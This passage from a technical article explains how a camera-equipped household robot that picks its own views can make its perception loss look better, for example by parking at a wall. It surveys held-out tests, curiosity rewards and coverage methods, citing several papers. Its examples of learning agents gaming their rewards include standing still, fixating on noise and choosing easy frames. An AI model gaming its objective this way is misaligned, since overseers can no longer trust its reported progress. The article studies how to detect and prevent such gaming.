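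Carreira and colleagues also included a blind baseline, which predicts from earlier correct answers without seeing the input frames. One step ahead, it scored 0.547 on the object task, against 0.463 for their own method, and its depth error was lower, at 1.256 against 1.595. Its performance is random out-of-stream, where it has no earlier answers to copy. It did worse than their method at predicting pixels (0.038 against 0.018), so the risk of rewarding copying is greatest when the targets change more slowly than the picture.

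Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, repeated the frame prediction test with different optimisers. Neighbouring video clips push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction, so their method removes the part of each update that points along the average of recent ones. On the indoor videos, two standard optimisers, RMSProp and AdamW, had the same in-stream loss of 0.033, but out-of-stream RMSProp's loss was 0.041 and AdamW's was 0.033. The in-stream loss didn't show AdamW's advantage, although a second measure of image quality, also taken in-stream, did. The new optimiser roughly matched AdamW on the indoor videos and beat both on head-camera video.

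An outside test can also show whether further training has damaged what a model learned earlier. Han and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on video of a walk through Venice, with the frames in order. Its accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet fell from 74.4% to 1.8% with AdamW and to 51.8% with their method.

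In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) judge their models by outside benchmarks. They train networks from scratch on up to 95 hours of city walks, hiding three quarters of each image and having the network reconstruct it. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, a network trained on a 12-hour walk scored 69.0. Sampling the same walk four times as densely lowered the score to 65.2. Four passes over the walk raised it to 71.7, but a single pass over about 50 hours, which included new walks, raised it further, to 73.8. This suggests that the household robot would learn more from recording another room than from recording the same hallway for longer.

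They also found that the optimiser from Han and colleagues lowered the Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3 with the smaller of two networks, but raised it from 58.2 to 60.6 with the larger one.

The result of an outside test also depends on how it is run. In their main tests, Martinović and colleagues trained each network further on the benchmark's own labelled images. On ImageNet, even a network with no video training reached 71.9%, while ordinary training on the walk reached 77.1% and their improved method 77.5%. When they froze the networks and trained only a small classifier on top, ordinary training scored 33.4% and the improved method 40.2%, which widened the gap between them from 0.4 points to 6.8. For an engineer who wants to know what the robot has learned from its own frames, the frozen test is more informative.

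People had recorded all these videos in advance, so none of the learners could make its stream easier. The experiments show how misleading an in-stream score can be because of repetition alone. A robot that picks its own views can make the score even more misleading by choosing easy ones.

### Agents that chose their own frames

*Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* is closer to the household robot's situation because its agents chose what they saw. Each agent moved around a simulated 10-by-10-metre room and could push or twist any visible object within two metres. A world model predicted each action from the frames before and after it. Two curious agents preferred actions that they expected to give this model a high loss, and a third agent acted at random.

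All three agents mostly moved about at first, and their training losses fell as their models learned how the agents' motion changes the view. The random agent's loss quickly reached a low value and stayed there. The curious agents' losses rose again because they had found the objects and begun to play with them, and play is much harder to predict than their own motion. The more active curious agent spent about 61% of its frames with an object, compared with 0.4% for the random agent.

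For the held-out test, the researchers used a random policy to collect data in sixteen copies of the simulation, each with a differently shaped object. They sorted the examples into the easy and hard sets, of 4,800 each, by whether an object was within reach just before the action. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different parts of the action. Its last row shows how well a simple classifier could identify the object's shape from what each network had learned.

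| Test | Random agent | Curious agent A | Curious agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set: forward motion | 96.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Easy set: rotation | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Hard set: forward motion | 90.4 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Hard set: force on the object | 42.1 | 51.1 | 45.1 |
| Hard set: twist on the object | 41.3 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Naming one of 16 shapes | 12.3 | 28.5 | 18.7 |

So the self-collected loss wrongly ranks the random agent first, although that agent's model is only slightly better on the easy set and clearly worse on the hard one. Tschantz and colleagues found the same reversal with their simulated bacteria.

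The random agent got easy frames without seeking them, because random movements in a large room rarely bring an object within reach. An agent that avoided objects on purpose would presumably have had an even lower training loss and learned even less about them. The experiment didn't include such an agent, so it can't show how much less it would learn.

### Building a held-out stream

An engineer could set up a held-out test for the household robot as follows:

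1. Choose who collects it. A person carries the robot's camera through the flat at the robot's height, or the robot drives a route that the engineer fixed in advance. The policy under test has no say. The test clips should also come from separate recordings, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Carreira and colleagues kept whole videos apart for this reason among others, drawing the two streams from a dataset's training and validation videos.
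2. Divide it by place and motion. Four places and three kinds of motion (camera still, camera moving, people or objects moving) make twelve groups. Fifty clips in each, filmed on different days, make 600.
3. Score the model with training switched off and keep the clips out of the replay buffer. The program should score a blind baseline on the same clips, such as copying the last frame, so that the engineer can see which groups are easy for any model.
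4. Report every group separately before averaging. An average over all 600 clips can hide a kitchen that has become worse.
5. Replace part of the set regularly, for example a quarter of the clips every month, and keep the rest for comparison.
6. Compare the held-out loss with the self-collected loss and look at how both have changed.

Fifty clips per group is enough to notice large changes. If losses within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 50 independent clips has a standard error of about 0.04. Testing two models on the same clips gives a more precise comparison, because a difficult clip is usually difficult for both. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across clips, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.014.

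Replacing the clips can make a better model look worse. Suppose last month's model had a loss of 0.30 on last month's set, and this month's model has a loss of 0.33 on the new set. If the engineer also runs the old model on the new set and gets 0.36, the new model has improved on the old one by 0.03, and the new set is harder by 0.06. This is the same split into learning and selection effects as before, except that here the engineer chose the new data.

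The difference between held-out and self-collected loss depends both on how narrow the robot's data are and on how hard the two sets of frames are to predict. In the head-camera test by Han and colleagues, all three optimisers had a lower loss out-of-stream than in-stream, for example 0.023 against 0.031. The held-out recordings may simply have been easier to predict, so the lower loss doesn't mean the models understood unfamiliar video better than the video they trained on.

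A frozen copy of an old model helps to separate improvement in the current model from easier frames. If the frozen copy also does better on the robot's latest frames than on its earlier ones, the frames have become easier, since the copy has not been trained further. De Lange and colleagues do something similar when they subtract the unadapted model's score from the adapted model's score on the same clips.

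| Self-collected loss | Held-out loss | Frozen copy's loss on the robot's frames | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The model sees better |
| Falls | Steady | Falls | The robot has moved to easier views |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Steady | The model has adapted to its own frames and little else |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The robot has moved to harder views and is learning from them |

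The robot that began to spend 70% of its time in the kitchen fits the last row, because its self-collected loss rose even though its model improved. On a held-out set with equal numbers of clips from each place, its loss would fall from 0.455 to 0.43. A frozen copy of its old model would have a loss of 0.542 on the new frames, so they were much harder than the old ones.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. If a robot learns a little about the kitchen and also spends more time at the wall, all three losses fall. The frozen copy then shows roughly how much of the fall in self-collected loss came from easier frames.

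### When the test becomes a target

A held-out set is most trustworthy when nothing depends on its result. Once engineers use it to choose between collection policies, they create an outer optimization loop, as they did when they compared robots by self-collected loss. The robot can't improve its score by parking at the wall, because it can't change which clips the program scores. But selection will now favour any policy whose data suit those particular clips.

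Suppose the engineer filmed all 600 clips in daylight. A policy that collects data only during the day would score better than one that divides its time between day and night, even if the family mostly uses the robot in the evening. Choosing policies by their score on the clips is harmless if the clips represent the robot's future use well. Otherwise the search favors policies that neglect the conditions missing from the clips.

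Chance can also make the chosen policy look better than it is. If 20 policies all have a true loss of 0.30, and random variation moves each score by about 0.02, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 0.263. The engineer would report a 12% improvement that does not exist. A second held-out set, which nobody uses for choosing, would give the winner a score near 0.30. That set stays reliable only if the engineer rarely looks at it, since every decision based on it makes it a little more like the first.

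If new clips are filmed in the robot's own home, the robot can also affect how easy they are. For example, keeping the kitchen door shut can make next month's hallway clips easier because fewer people walk through the hallway. This can happen even when an engineer chooses the clips. Scoring an old model on the earlier and new clips would show that the new ones were easier, but not that the robot was the cause.

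### What the clips leave out

Keeping the clips fixed avoids that problem, but they go out of date. The family buys a new table, a child starts to crawl, and the kitchen in the clips stops resembling the one the robot works in. A model that has kept up with these changes may score worse on the old clips than one that has not. The robot also keeps gathering frames of the same rooms, so its training data comes to cover some of what the old clips show.

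The engineer also has to decide whether the clips should come from this flat or from others. De Lange and colleagues adapted models to each of ten people and tested each model on everyone's recordings. The models did best on recordings of the person they had adapted to, which they had also trained on, and mostly did worse on other people's recordings than before adaptation. Clips from other homes may therefore make a robot that has adapted to its own home appear to have deteriorated, while clips from only its own home won't show whether it would cope after a move. Carreira and colleagues recommend improving both scores, but an engineer choosing between two models still needs to know which score matters more.

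The proportions of easy and hard examples in a test set can change which agent scores higher. In the simulated playroom, the researchers made the hard set as large as the easy one. Averaged over both sets, the random agent recognised its forward motion 93.2% of the time and the more active curious agent 95.6%. If the researchers had kept the natural proportions, with objects in about 0.4% of frames, the random agent would have scored higher, at about 96.0% compared with 95.3%.

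Both proportions are valid. The natural one describes what a randomly moving agent encounters, and the equal one suits an agent expected to handle objects. A held-out stream, like the measure of breadth that Bliek lacked, requires someone to decide how much each view counts. The engineer makes this decision by choosing which clips to film and how many to put in each group, so the stream measures perception for a particular use of the robot.

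## Rewarding the robot for what it cannot yet predict

A held-out stream can show that the household robot has spent the month at the wall, but it doesn't make the robot go anywhere else. A designer can give the robot a reason to move by rewarding the policy when the model's loss is high. Training still adjusts the model to lower its loss on the stored frames, but the policy gets more reward the higher the model's loss is on each new frame.

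*Remember to be Curious* (2026), a paper on simulated agents that explore buildings, traces the idea of rewarding prediction error to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). Zarifis and colleagues cite another of his 1991 papers for the idea of rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, which can send a robot to quite different places.

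Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, write the reversal as a game between the model and the policy. With θ for the model's parameters and φ for the policy's, as before, it is

max over φ, min over θ: Σ d(x; φ) · ℓ(θ, x).

The earlier robot split its time equally between the wall and the kitchen. One gradient step on its policy to reduce the loss raised its share of time at the wall from 50% to 54%. Reversing the sign of that step lowers the share to 46% instead and raises the average loss from 0.31 to 0.331.

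This game can favour variety if the model cannot fit every view at once. The model limited to one brightness guess had its highest loss when the robot split its time equally between the lit and dark rooms, so the policy would now choose that split. If the model can learn all four places separately, the policy can raise the loss most by spending all its time at the street window.

### When standing still pays

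Du and colleagues used a contrastive loss on two copies of each frame, each cropped, flipped or recoloured differently. The policy moved a simulated agent through scanned homes, and at first its reward was the whole loss. They found that the agent could maximise this reward by standing still, because copies of identical frames are as hard to pair correctly as copies of the household robot's frames of the wall.

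They fixed this by basing the reward only on the two copies of the same frame:

r = 1 − sim(z₁, z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the encodings of the copies and sim is their similarity, which is at most 1. Two crops of a white wall look alike, so the reward there is close to zero. In the kitchen, one crop might show the stove and the other a shelf, and an encoder that has not learned to connect them would earn the policy a higher reward. The other frames no longer enter the formula, so repeating a view doesn't raise the reward. The model itself still trains on the full loss.

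After this change, the agent explored more floor than one trained to reach given destinations, and about as much as one rewarded for visiting new floor tiles. Its images were slightly more varied, scoring 0.728 on a measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.717 for the agent rewarded for new tiles and 0.708 for random movement. Du and colleagues report that the resulting encoder matched or outperformed one trained on ImageNet when they reused it for navigation tasks. They had to freeze the encoder first, because the noisy feedback from those tasks could quickly destroy what it had learned.

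### Stuck at the street window

The simplest reward for a hard view is the *raw error*, r = ℓ(θ, x). With this reward, the household robot goes to the window first, because the loss there, 1.00, is the highest in the flat. As the model learns, that loss falls towards its irreducible error of 0.70, which is still higher than the kitchen's 0.60. The robot therefore stays at the window, and the model never learns how the cupboard door swings.

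Researchers call this the *white noise problem* or the *noisy TV problem*. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives a more dangerous example, in which a robot might keep running into a wall at high speed. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the wall and the robot's body.

Raw error can work well as a reward where most things are predictable. Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, trained a movable gaze in two simple simulated worlds. In one, the gaze covered a sixteenth of the picture at a time. A memory network reconstructed the whole picture from these glimpses, and the gaze policy's reward was the reconstruction error inside the gaze window.

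In the simpler grid world, the gaze first went to the walls, which took up many pixels that the network could not yet reconstruct. As the error there fell, the gaze moved to the simulated player, then the goal, and finally the enemies. The enemies moved in straight lines and bounced off obstacles, so the network could learn to predict them too. Sahni and Isbell tested the network on full pictures from unseen episodes, including the parts outside the gaze. Its error in the grid world was 0.0056, compared with 0.0077 for a random gaze. In the other world, it was 0.052, compared with 0.061. They acknowledge that their method does not deal with noise.

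One way to reduce the attraction of noise is to train several world models and reward their *disagreement*:

r = (1/N) · Σⱼ ‖Pⱼ(s, m) − P̄(s, m)‖²,

where Pⱼ is the prediction of model j and P̄ is the average of the N predictions. Suppose three models predict that a pixel of the street will have a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their disagreement is 0.06. If they all learn that the average brightness is 0.5, the disagreement is zero, although none of them can say whether the next car will be black or white. The robot then has no reason to stay at the window. This only works if training brings the models to the same prediction.

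*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* measures prediction error in an encoding instead of in pixels. It trains the encoder to infer the agent's action from the frames before and after it. This training does little to make the encoder represent leaves or traffic that the robot's actions don't affect.

### A reward for getting better

The most direct reward would be the fall in held-out loss after the model trains on a new observation:

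r = L_test(θ_before) − L_test(θ_after).

Over a month, these rewards add up to the total improvement in held-out loss, because the intermediate losses cancel. Staying at the wall earns almost nothing, and so does watching traffic once the model has learned its regular features. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, explain why this reward is rarely practical. The program would have to run the whole test after every step, and an agent in an unfamiliar place may not have a suitable test set. For the household robot, the engineer could use the 600 clips, but they would then become a training target, and the engineer would need a second held-out set to check the model.

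*Learning progress* is the rate at which the model's error on some kind of observation is falling. In the four-place example, the model can still remove 0.45 of its loss in the kitchen, 0.30 at the window, 0.15 in the corridor and 0.01 at the wall. Suppose each visit removes a tenth of the removable loss left at that place, and the robot always goes where the next visit will remove the most.

The robot starts in the kitchen, where the first visit earns 0.045. After four visits, the window offers slightly more, and the robot alternates between the two. The corridor becomes the best choice after 18 visits. The robot first looks at the wall on its 97th visit, when no place has more than 0.01 left to gain.

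The table compares this robot with three others. Each figure is the model's average loss with all four places counted equally.

| Where the robot goes | After 20 visits | After 96 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Highest loss | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Each place equally often | 0.362 | 0.246 |
| Largest remaining gain | 0.331 | 0.237 |

Seeking the highest loss works better than staying at the wall but worse than following a simple rota. Seeking the largest gain works best, though the rota nearly catches up once it has given every place enough practice. The example assumes that the robot knows the remaining gains, but a real robot would have to estimate them.

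Once the robot has learned all it can from the flat, learning progress is zero everywhere and the robot has no reason to avoid the wall. A small penalty for using the battery would then be enough to keep it parked there. This does no harm while the flat stays the same, but if the family buys a new table, the parked robot won't collect the frames that would show there is something new to learn.

### Comparing like with like

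A robot can estimate its progress by checking whether its recent errors are smaller than the ones before. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that this estimate fails if the robot has changed activity in between. When the household robot drives from the kitchen to the wall, its recent error drops from 0.60 to 0.02. The robot is rewarded for 0.58 of progress, although the model could gain at most 0.45 by learning about the kitchen. This reward comes from the selection effect, not the learning effect. Going back to the kitchen would subtract the same 0.58, but a robot that considers only its next reward would ignore this.

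Their method, *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, compares errors only within the same kind of situation. The robot stores every experience and starts with a single region that contains them all. When a region holds too many experiences, the program splits it in two along one sensor or motor value, choosing the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. The progress in a region is

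ē(t − 15) − ē(t),

where t counts the predictions made in that region and ē(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 errors. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, and sometimes acts at random. Moving from the kitchen to the wall no longer earns a reward if they belong to different regions. The problem can still occur inside a region, for example if the robot starts visiting the kitchen only at night and the program has not yet separated night from day.

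Oudeyer and colleagues first tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy, which reacted to the pitch of those sounds. In one range of pitches, the toy moved at random, so there was nothing to learn. In another range, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In the third, it stayed still, and the robot had to learn how its wheel speeds changed the distance.

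For about 250 steps, the robot tried all pitches equally. It then concentrated on making the toy jump to it, and once it could predict the jump well, it switched to the range in which the toy stayed still. It consistently avoided the random range.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the robots on a separate set of examples in which the toy stayed still. A robot that acted at random learned fastest at first, because a third of its actions were relevant from the start. In a typical run, the curious robot's error levelled off at about 0.090 after 5,000 actions, while the random robot's levelled off at 0.096 after 11,000. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot's error levelled off about 2.6 times faster. The difference in final error in the typical run was smaller than the standard deviation of the curious robot's final error between runs, which was 0.009. A third robot sought the largest expected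 error and wasted time on situations that taught it nothing useful.

The second test used a real AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, and hit things with its leg. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. In one run, the robot first spent a while looking around. Then it started biting, and later hitting, in all directions, mostly at nothing. After that it concentrated on biting the one toy it could bite, and later it learned to hit the toy that would swing.

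Each run took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The full sequence, from looking around to skilled biting and hitting, appeared in 34% of runs. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included one of successful hitting, although nobody had programmed either as a goal. The robot had only three yes-or-no sensors, which made its perception problem much easier than that of a robot with a camera, and the toys returned to rest before each new action.

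### An old model and a new one

Instead of sorting situations into regions, a program can score two versions of the model on the same frame:

r = ℓ(θ_old, x) − ℓ(θ_new, x).

If the old model has a loss of 0.60 on a kitchen frame and the new one has a loss of 0.55, the robot gets a reward of 0.05. If both have a loss of 0.70 on a street frame, it gets no reward. Both models are scored on the same frame, so the robot can't earn this reward just by moving to an easier one.

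The result depends on how old the old model is. *δ-Progress* uses the model from δ updates ago. If δ is small, the two models may be too similar for the difference to be informative, but a large δ means storing many copies of the network. Kim and colleagues found anything above three copies impractical. Their alternative, *γ-Progress*, keeps one old model and moves it slightly towards the new one after each update:

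θ_old ← γ · θ_old + (1 − γ) · θ_new.

They set γ to 0.9995, so the old model lags behind by about 2,000 updates on average and needs only one extra copy.

They tested these rewards in a simulated room where an agent stood in the centre and could only turn. Each quarter of the room contained one or two spheres, and the agent could watch only one quarter at a time. In the "mixture" world, one sphere stayed still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and the last quarter showed lifelike behaviour, such as a chase or a game of peekaboo. In the "noise" world, three quarters showed random movement and one showed lifelike behaviour. The lifelike behaviour had eight versions.

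The table gives each method's final performance relative to an agent that turned at random. Performance is the inverse of the loss on separate test cases, so higher is better. "Fixated on noise" means that the agent favoured random movement clearly more than the random agent did in the noise world. *Random network distillation* (RND) rewards views for which a trained network can't yet reproduce the output of a fixed random network, which suggests that the views are new.

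| Reward | Mixture world | Noise world | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress (δ = 1) | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement of three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Raw error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Rewarding raw error worked worse than turning at random in both worlds. Disagreement did no better in the mixture world, because the three models' predictions for the random spheres never converged. With δ-Progress, the agent avoided the noise but usually showed no preference for anything else. With γ-Progress, it watched the lifelike spheres intensively early on, then watched them less as its predictions improved, much as the household robot would move on from the kitchen.

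The size of the advantage is uncertain. The two γ-Progress figures have standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, and the error bars in the plots come from only the best five of ten runs. Kim and colleagues also gave the agent the exact positions of the spheres in view, so it did not have to learn from pixels. With a camera, it would also have to distinguish pixel changes caused by a person from those caused by a shadow or sensor noise.

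### Two errors and a baseline

Zarifis and colleagues do learn from pixels. Their system, DySCOVER, trains one network to compress and reconstruct camera images and a second to predict the next image's encoding. The *visual error* e_V is the reconstruction loss on the frame that follows an action. The *prediction error* e_W is the difference between the predicted encoding and the real one, plus the difference between the images that the decoder makes from them. Comparing two decoded images prevents flaws in the decoder from counting as failures of prediction. The policy's reward is

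r = α · e_V + β · e_W,

with weights α and β that balance the two terms.

An arm that holds still in an unusual pose can produce a high visual error, but its next frame is easy to predict. When the arm knocks over a block, the scenes before and after may both be easy to reconstruct, while the fall is hard to predict. In one example, the prediction error often rose when the arm moved an object, but the visual error showed no clear relation to those moments.

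When the reward is raw prediction error, the policy can increase it by making large, jerky movements, whether or not the model learns anything from them. A large movement changes the encoding more than a small one, so the prediction error is usually larger. Zarifis and colleagues saw such movements in example runs but did not measure how common they were.

Their remedy is a small additional network that estimates the error b to expect, given the current encoding, the action and the recent history. It learns from errors recorded in earlier training cycles. The adjusted reward is

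r_W = max(0, ln(e_W + ε) − ln(b + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. If a wide swing of the arm usually gives an error of 0.30 and does so again, it earns nothing. A gentle push with an error of 0.06, where the network expected 0.02, earns ln 3, or about 1.1. In the example runs, the arm moved more smoothly with this reward but still reached a variety of poses.

The adjustment reduces the robot's incentive to seek noise but does not eliminate it. Suppose the expected error at the street window is 0.70, and the actual error is 0.50 on half the frames and 0.90 on the rest. The robot's reward is ln(0.90/0.70), or about 0.25, on the harder frames and zero instead of a negative amount on the easier ones. It therefore gets about 0.13 per frame on average, even if it never learns more about the traffic. At a wall where the error hardly varies, it would get almost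 nothing.

The main test used a simulated arm with a human-like hand. After 10 million steps, Zarifis and colleagues scored each image model on the 3,000 independently rendered images.

| How the arm collected data | Squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Change from visual error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.08 | 25.9% higher |
| Visual error | 3.24 | – |
| Prediction error | 3.12 | 3.7% lower |
| Both, raw | 3.02 | 6.8% lower |
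| Both, with adjusted prediction error | 2.77 | 14.5% lower |

The adjusted version needed about 4 million steps to match what visual error alone achieved in 10 million. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for visual error and 4.1% for the adjusted version. The 14.5% improvement is well above both. The 3.7% improvement from prediction error alone is less certain, and Zarifis and colleagues do not report its variation between seeds.

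The adjusted version also had a 15.3% lower error than the version using visual error alone with a replay buffer of 16,000 frames instead of 200,000, and a 9.5% lower error on a different arm. In a shorter preliminary test with another gripper, the improvement was about 3%.

They then added objects and trained for another million steps. In this scene, the adjusted version's lead was much larger on the robot and the objects than over the whole picture. The arm also handled the objects more, moving an average of 5.5 of them by more than 5 cm per cycle, compared with 4.6 for visual error alone. The largest displacement was 17.9 cm, compared with 12.2 cm. Part of the advantage could have come from starting with a better image model, so Zarifis and colleagues gave the visual-error policy the same starting model. Its final error was still 5.2% higher than the adjusted version's.

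The experiments were all run in simulation with a fixed camera. The arm could change the scene but could not turn the camera to a wall or a window, so the experiments don't test the main risk with the household robot. They also don't show how well the adjusted reward handles noise, because the scenes contained nothing like the busy street. Zarifis and colleagues measured only reconstruction and left to future work whether the image model helps with tasks such as picking things up.

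Bhaskara and Wang's workshop paper *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) also compares errors with a learned baseline. According to Zarifis and colleagues, it rewards deviations from the expected prediction error, which makes the agent less likely to seek errors that stay high without being informative.

### When the model forgets

A reward based on error or progress assumes that the model retains what it has learned. If the model forgets one room while the robot is in another, the first room becomes rewarding again. This can be useful. In Sahni and Isbell's grid world, the error on walls and goals rose while the gaze followed the player, and the gaze briefly returned to them.

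This reward can also trap the robot. The network in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* learns gradually over many episodes and keeps no record of the current building, so an agent can look at a surprising corner, turn away, look back and collect the reward again. When *Remember to be Curious* tested this method in scanned homes, the agents spun in place or got stuck against obstacles.

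The paper's own method builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of each home during training. After every movement, the program renders the reconstruction's predicted view from the new position. It then blurs and shrinks the predicted and real images, so that fine texture counts for less, and computes the mean squared error between them. The policy receives a reward of 0.5 if this error is above a fixed threshold and a tiny penalty otherwise. Once the reconstruction includes a room, looking at it again no longer earns the reward.

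The policy also needs a memory, because it may have to cross familiar rooms, where it earns no reward, to reach a new one. It receives the history of camera images and actions, and does not use the reconstruction after training.

In 100 unfamiliar homes, the trained agent saw 56.5% of the reachable surface within 256 steps. The best map-based method in the comparison, which used a depth sensor, saw 52.7%. After 1,024 steps, the two were almost equal at 74.9% and 74.6%, while the best map-based method without a depth sensor reached 68.9%. When the reconstruction kept only the last 64 frames, the agent rarely wandered far.

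These homes contained nothing that moved. At the household robot's window, the reconstruction could not predict the next car, so the robot would earn the full 0.5 each time a car changed the picture enough. The fixed reward is also the same for a slightly unfamiliar view and a completely unknown room, provided both are above the threshold. The tests measured how much of each home the agent saw and how well it could later learn to find apples or match a target image, but not whether its images would train a better perception model.

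## Choosing data for coverage instead of for the loss

Curiosity rewards still let the perception loss steer the robot, although usually towards more useful views. A designer can prevent this by choosing the robot's destinations with a rule that never uses the loss, such as a timetable. Unlike context swapping, a timetable also keeps the robot from staying at the nearest wall.

Engineers can accidentally reintroduce the incentive to seek easy observations if they choose between rules for collecting data for coverage by comparing the loss on the data each rule collects. They need to compare the rules by loss on held-out data instead.

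### A timetable for the flat

The simplest rule is a *quota*, a fixed share of time for each place. If the household robot must spend a quarter of its time in each of the four places and sees a representative sample of each, it can lower its average loss of 0.455 only by learning.

A policy that controls the timing can still choose easy moments. Suppose the kitchen's loss of 0.60 comes from a loss of 0.90 during the busy third of the day and 0.45 during the rest. A robot that fills its kitchen quota only when nobody is cooking lowers its average loss to 0.4175 without learning anything. The engineer can prevent this by drawing the times and camera directions at random.

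Separate quotas for day and night would also help, but the number of quotas grows quickly. Four places, two times of day and three kinds of motion make 24 groups, and the robot can't fill some of them by itself. For example, it can't make people walk through the kitchen at midnight.

### Driving to the edge of the map

Quotas need a list of places, which a robot in a new flat doesn't have. With *frontier exploration*, the robot builds the list as it moves. It divides its map into cells that are empty, occupied or unknown. A *frontier* is a group of neighbouring cells on the boundary between empty and unknown space. The robot drives to a frontier, fills in part of the map with its sensors, and picks another frontier. The project page *Frontier-Based Exploration* describes how a Nomad 200, a wheeled robot, explored a real office this way.

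This rule doesn't keep the household robot at the wall, since a mapped wall has no frontier, but it doesn't send the robot back to the kitchen either. One look at six in the morning is enough to map the kitchen, so the robot may never see the cupboard door swing. A designer could mark each cell as unknown again after a day, which would send the robot back to rooms it has already mapped.

### Spreading the visits

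Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, turn even coverage into an objective that a learning system can pursue:

max over π: H(d_π) = −Σ d_π(s) · ln d_π(s).

Here d_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s. The same entropy gave the best log loss for a model forecasting the next place, but now the robot tries to raise it.

A fixed reward for each state would not produce an even spread, because some policy at a corner, such as one that never leaves the kitchen, would always be among the best. Adjusting a single policy step by step may also stop short of the maximum. Entropy is concave in the visit shares, but Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which it is not concave in the policy. Their algorithm therefore builds a mixture of policies:

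1. Start with any policy as the only member of the mixture.
2. Run the mixture and estimate how often it visits each state. For each run, the program picks one member at random and follows it throughout.
3. Reward each state by the derivative of the entropy with respect to its share, which is −ln d(s) − 1. Rarely visited states get the highest reward.
4. Train a new policy to maximise this reward.
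5. Add the new policy with a small weight η, multiply the old weights by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

Suppose the household robot starts with the wall-seeker's schedule and η is 0.1. Without the constant, the reward is 0.06 at the wall and 3.91 in each of the other, rarely visited places. The first new policy therefore stays in one of those places, say the corridor, and the next two stay in the kitchen and at the window.

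| Policies added | Wall | Corridor | Kitchen | Window | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 84.6% | 11.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 0.97 |
| 12 | 26.5% | 22.0% | 24.4% | 27.0% | 1.38 |

Each new policy is at a corner, but the mixture spreads the visits. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture gets as close to the maximum as desired after enough rounds. Their bound is very conservative. With four places, it requires nearly 800,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats, whereas the example gets within 0.01 nats in twelve rounds.

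Entropy falls only slightly when the robot neglects one place entirely. A robot that never visits the window but divides its time equally between the other three places has an entropy of 1.10 nats, only 0.29 below the maximum. In their experiments, Hazan and colleagues instead minimised the relative entropy from a uniform distribution to the robot's visits, KL(uniform, d), which is infinite if the robot never visits one of the places.

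The reward −ln d(s) is also a log loss, but for a model of the robot's visits. In these experiments that model was a table of visit counts, so training a perception model would not change it.

### A robot arm that plays overnight

*PlayWorld* applies a looser form of coverage to a real robot arm. Yin and colleagues describe one ideal approach as choosing the actions that most reduce the world model's uncertainty, but found this hard to make reliable. Uncertainty estimates from a video model that is still training can be unstable as a live reward. The model also needs frequent updates as data arrive, and the drifting reward makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe.

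They replaced uncertainty with what they call a simple proxy, which is to vary the robot's behaviour as much as possible while keeping it close to the actions its policy naturally takes. The variety comes from the tasks that one model proposes and a second, π0.5, attempts, not from maximising a diversity score. The proposer varies the verbs and nouns in its instructions, for example "Drag the blue towel across the table", because unfamiliar wording often makes π0.5 move quite differently. The objects stay where each attempt left them, so the next attempt starts from a new arrangement. If an object drifts out of a taped square, the proposer instructs the robot to move it back.

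Limits on each joint prevent drastic movements. The researchers collected 30 hours of play with a bowl and toys, blocks, and a towel. They then checked coverage by encoding the images with CLIP, an existing image network, and plotting the encodings in two dimensions. Robot play covered a visibly wider area of the plot than human demonstrations, which clustered around successful attempts.

They then trained the same video model on different datasets and had it predict more than 500 clips from over 20 robot policies. The table gives the *LPIPS*, which measures the difference between predicted and real images using a neural network's features. Lower is better.

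| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
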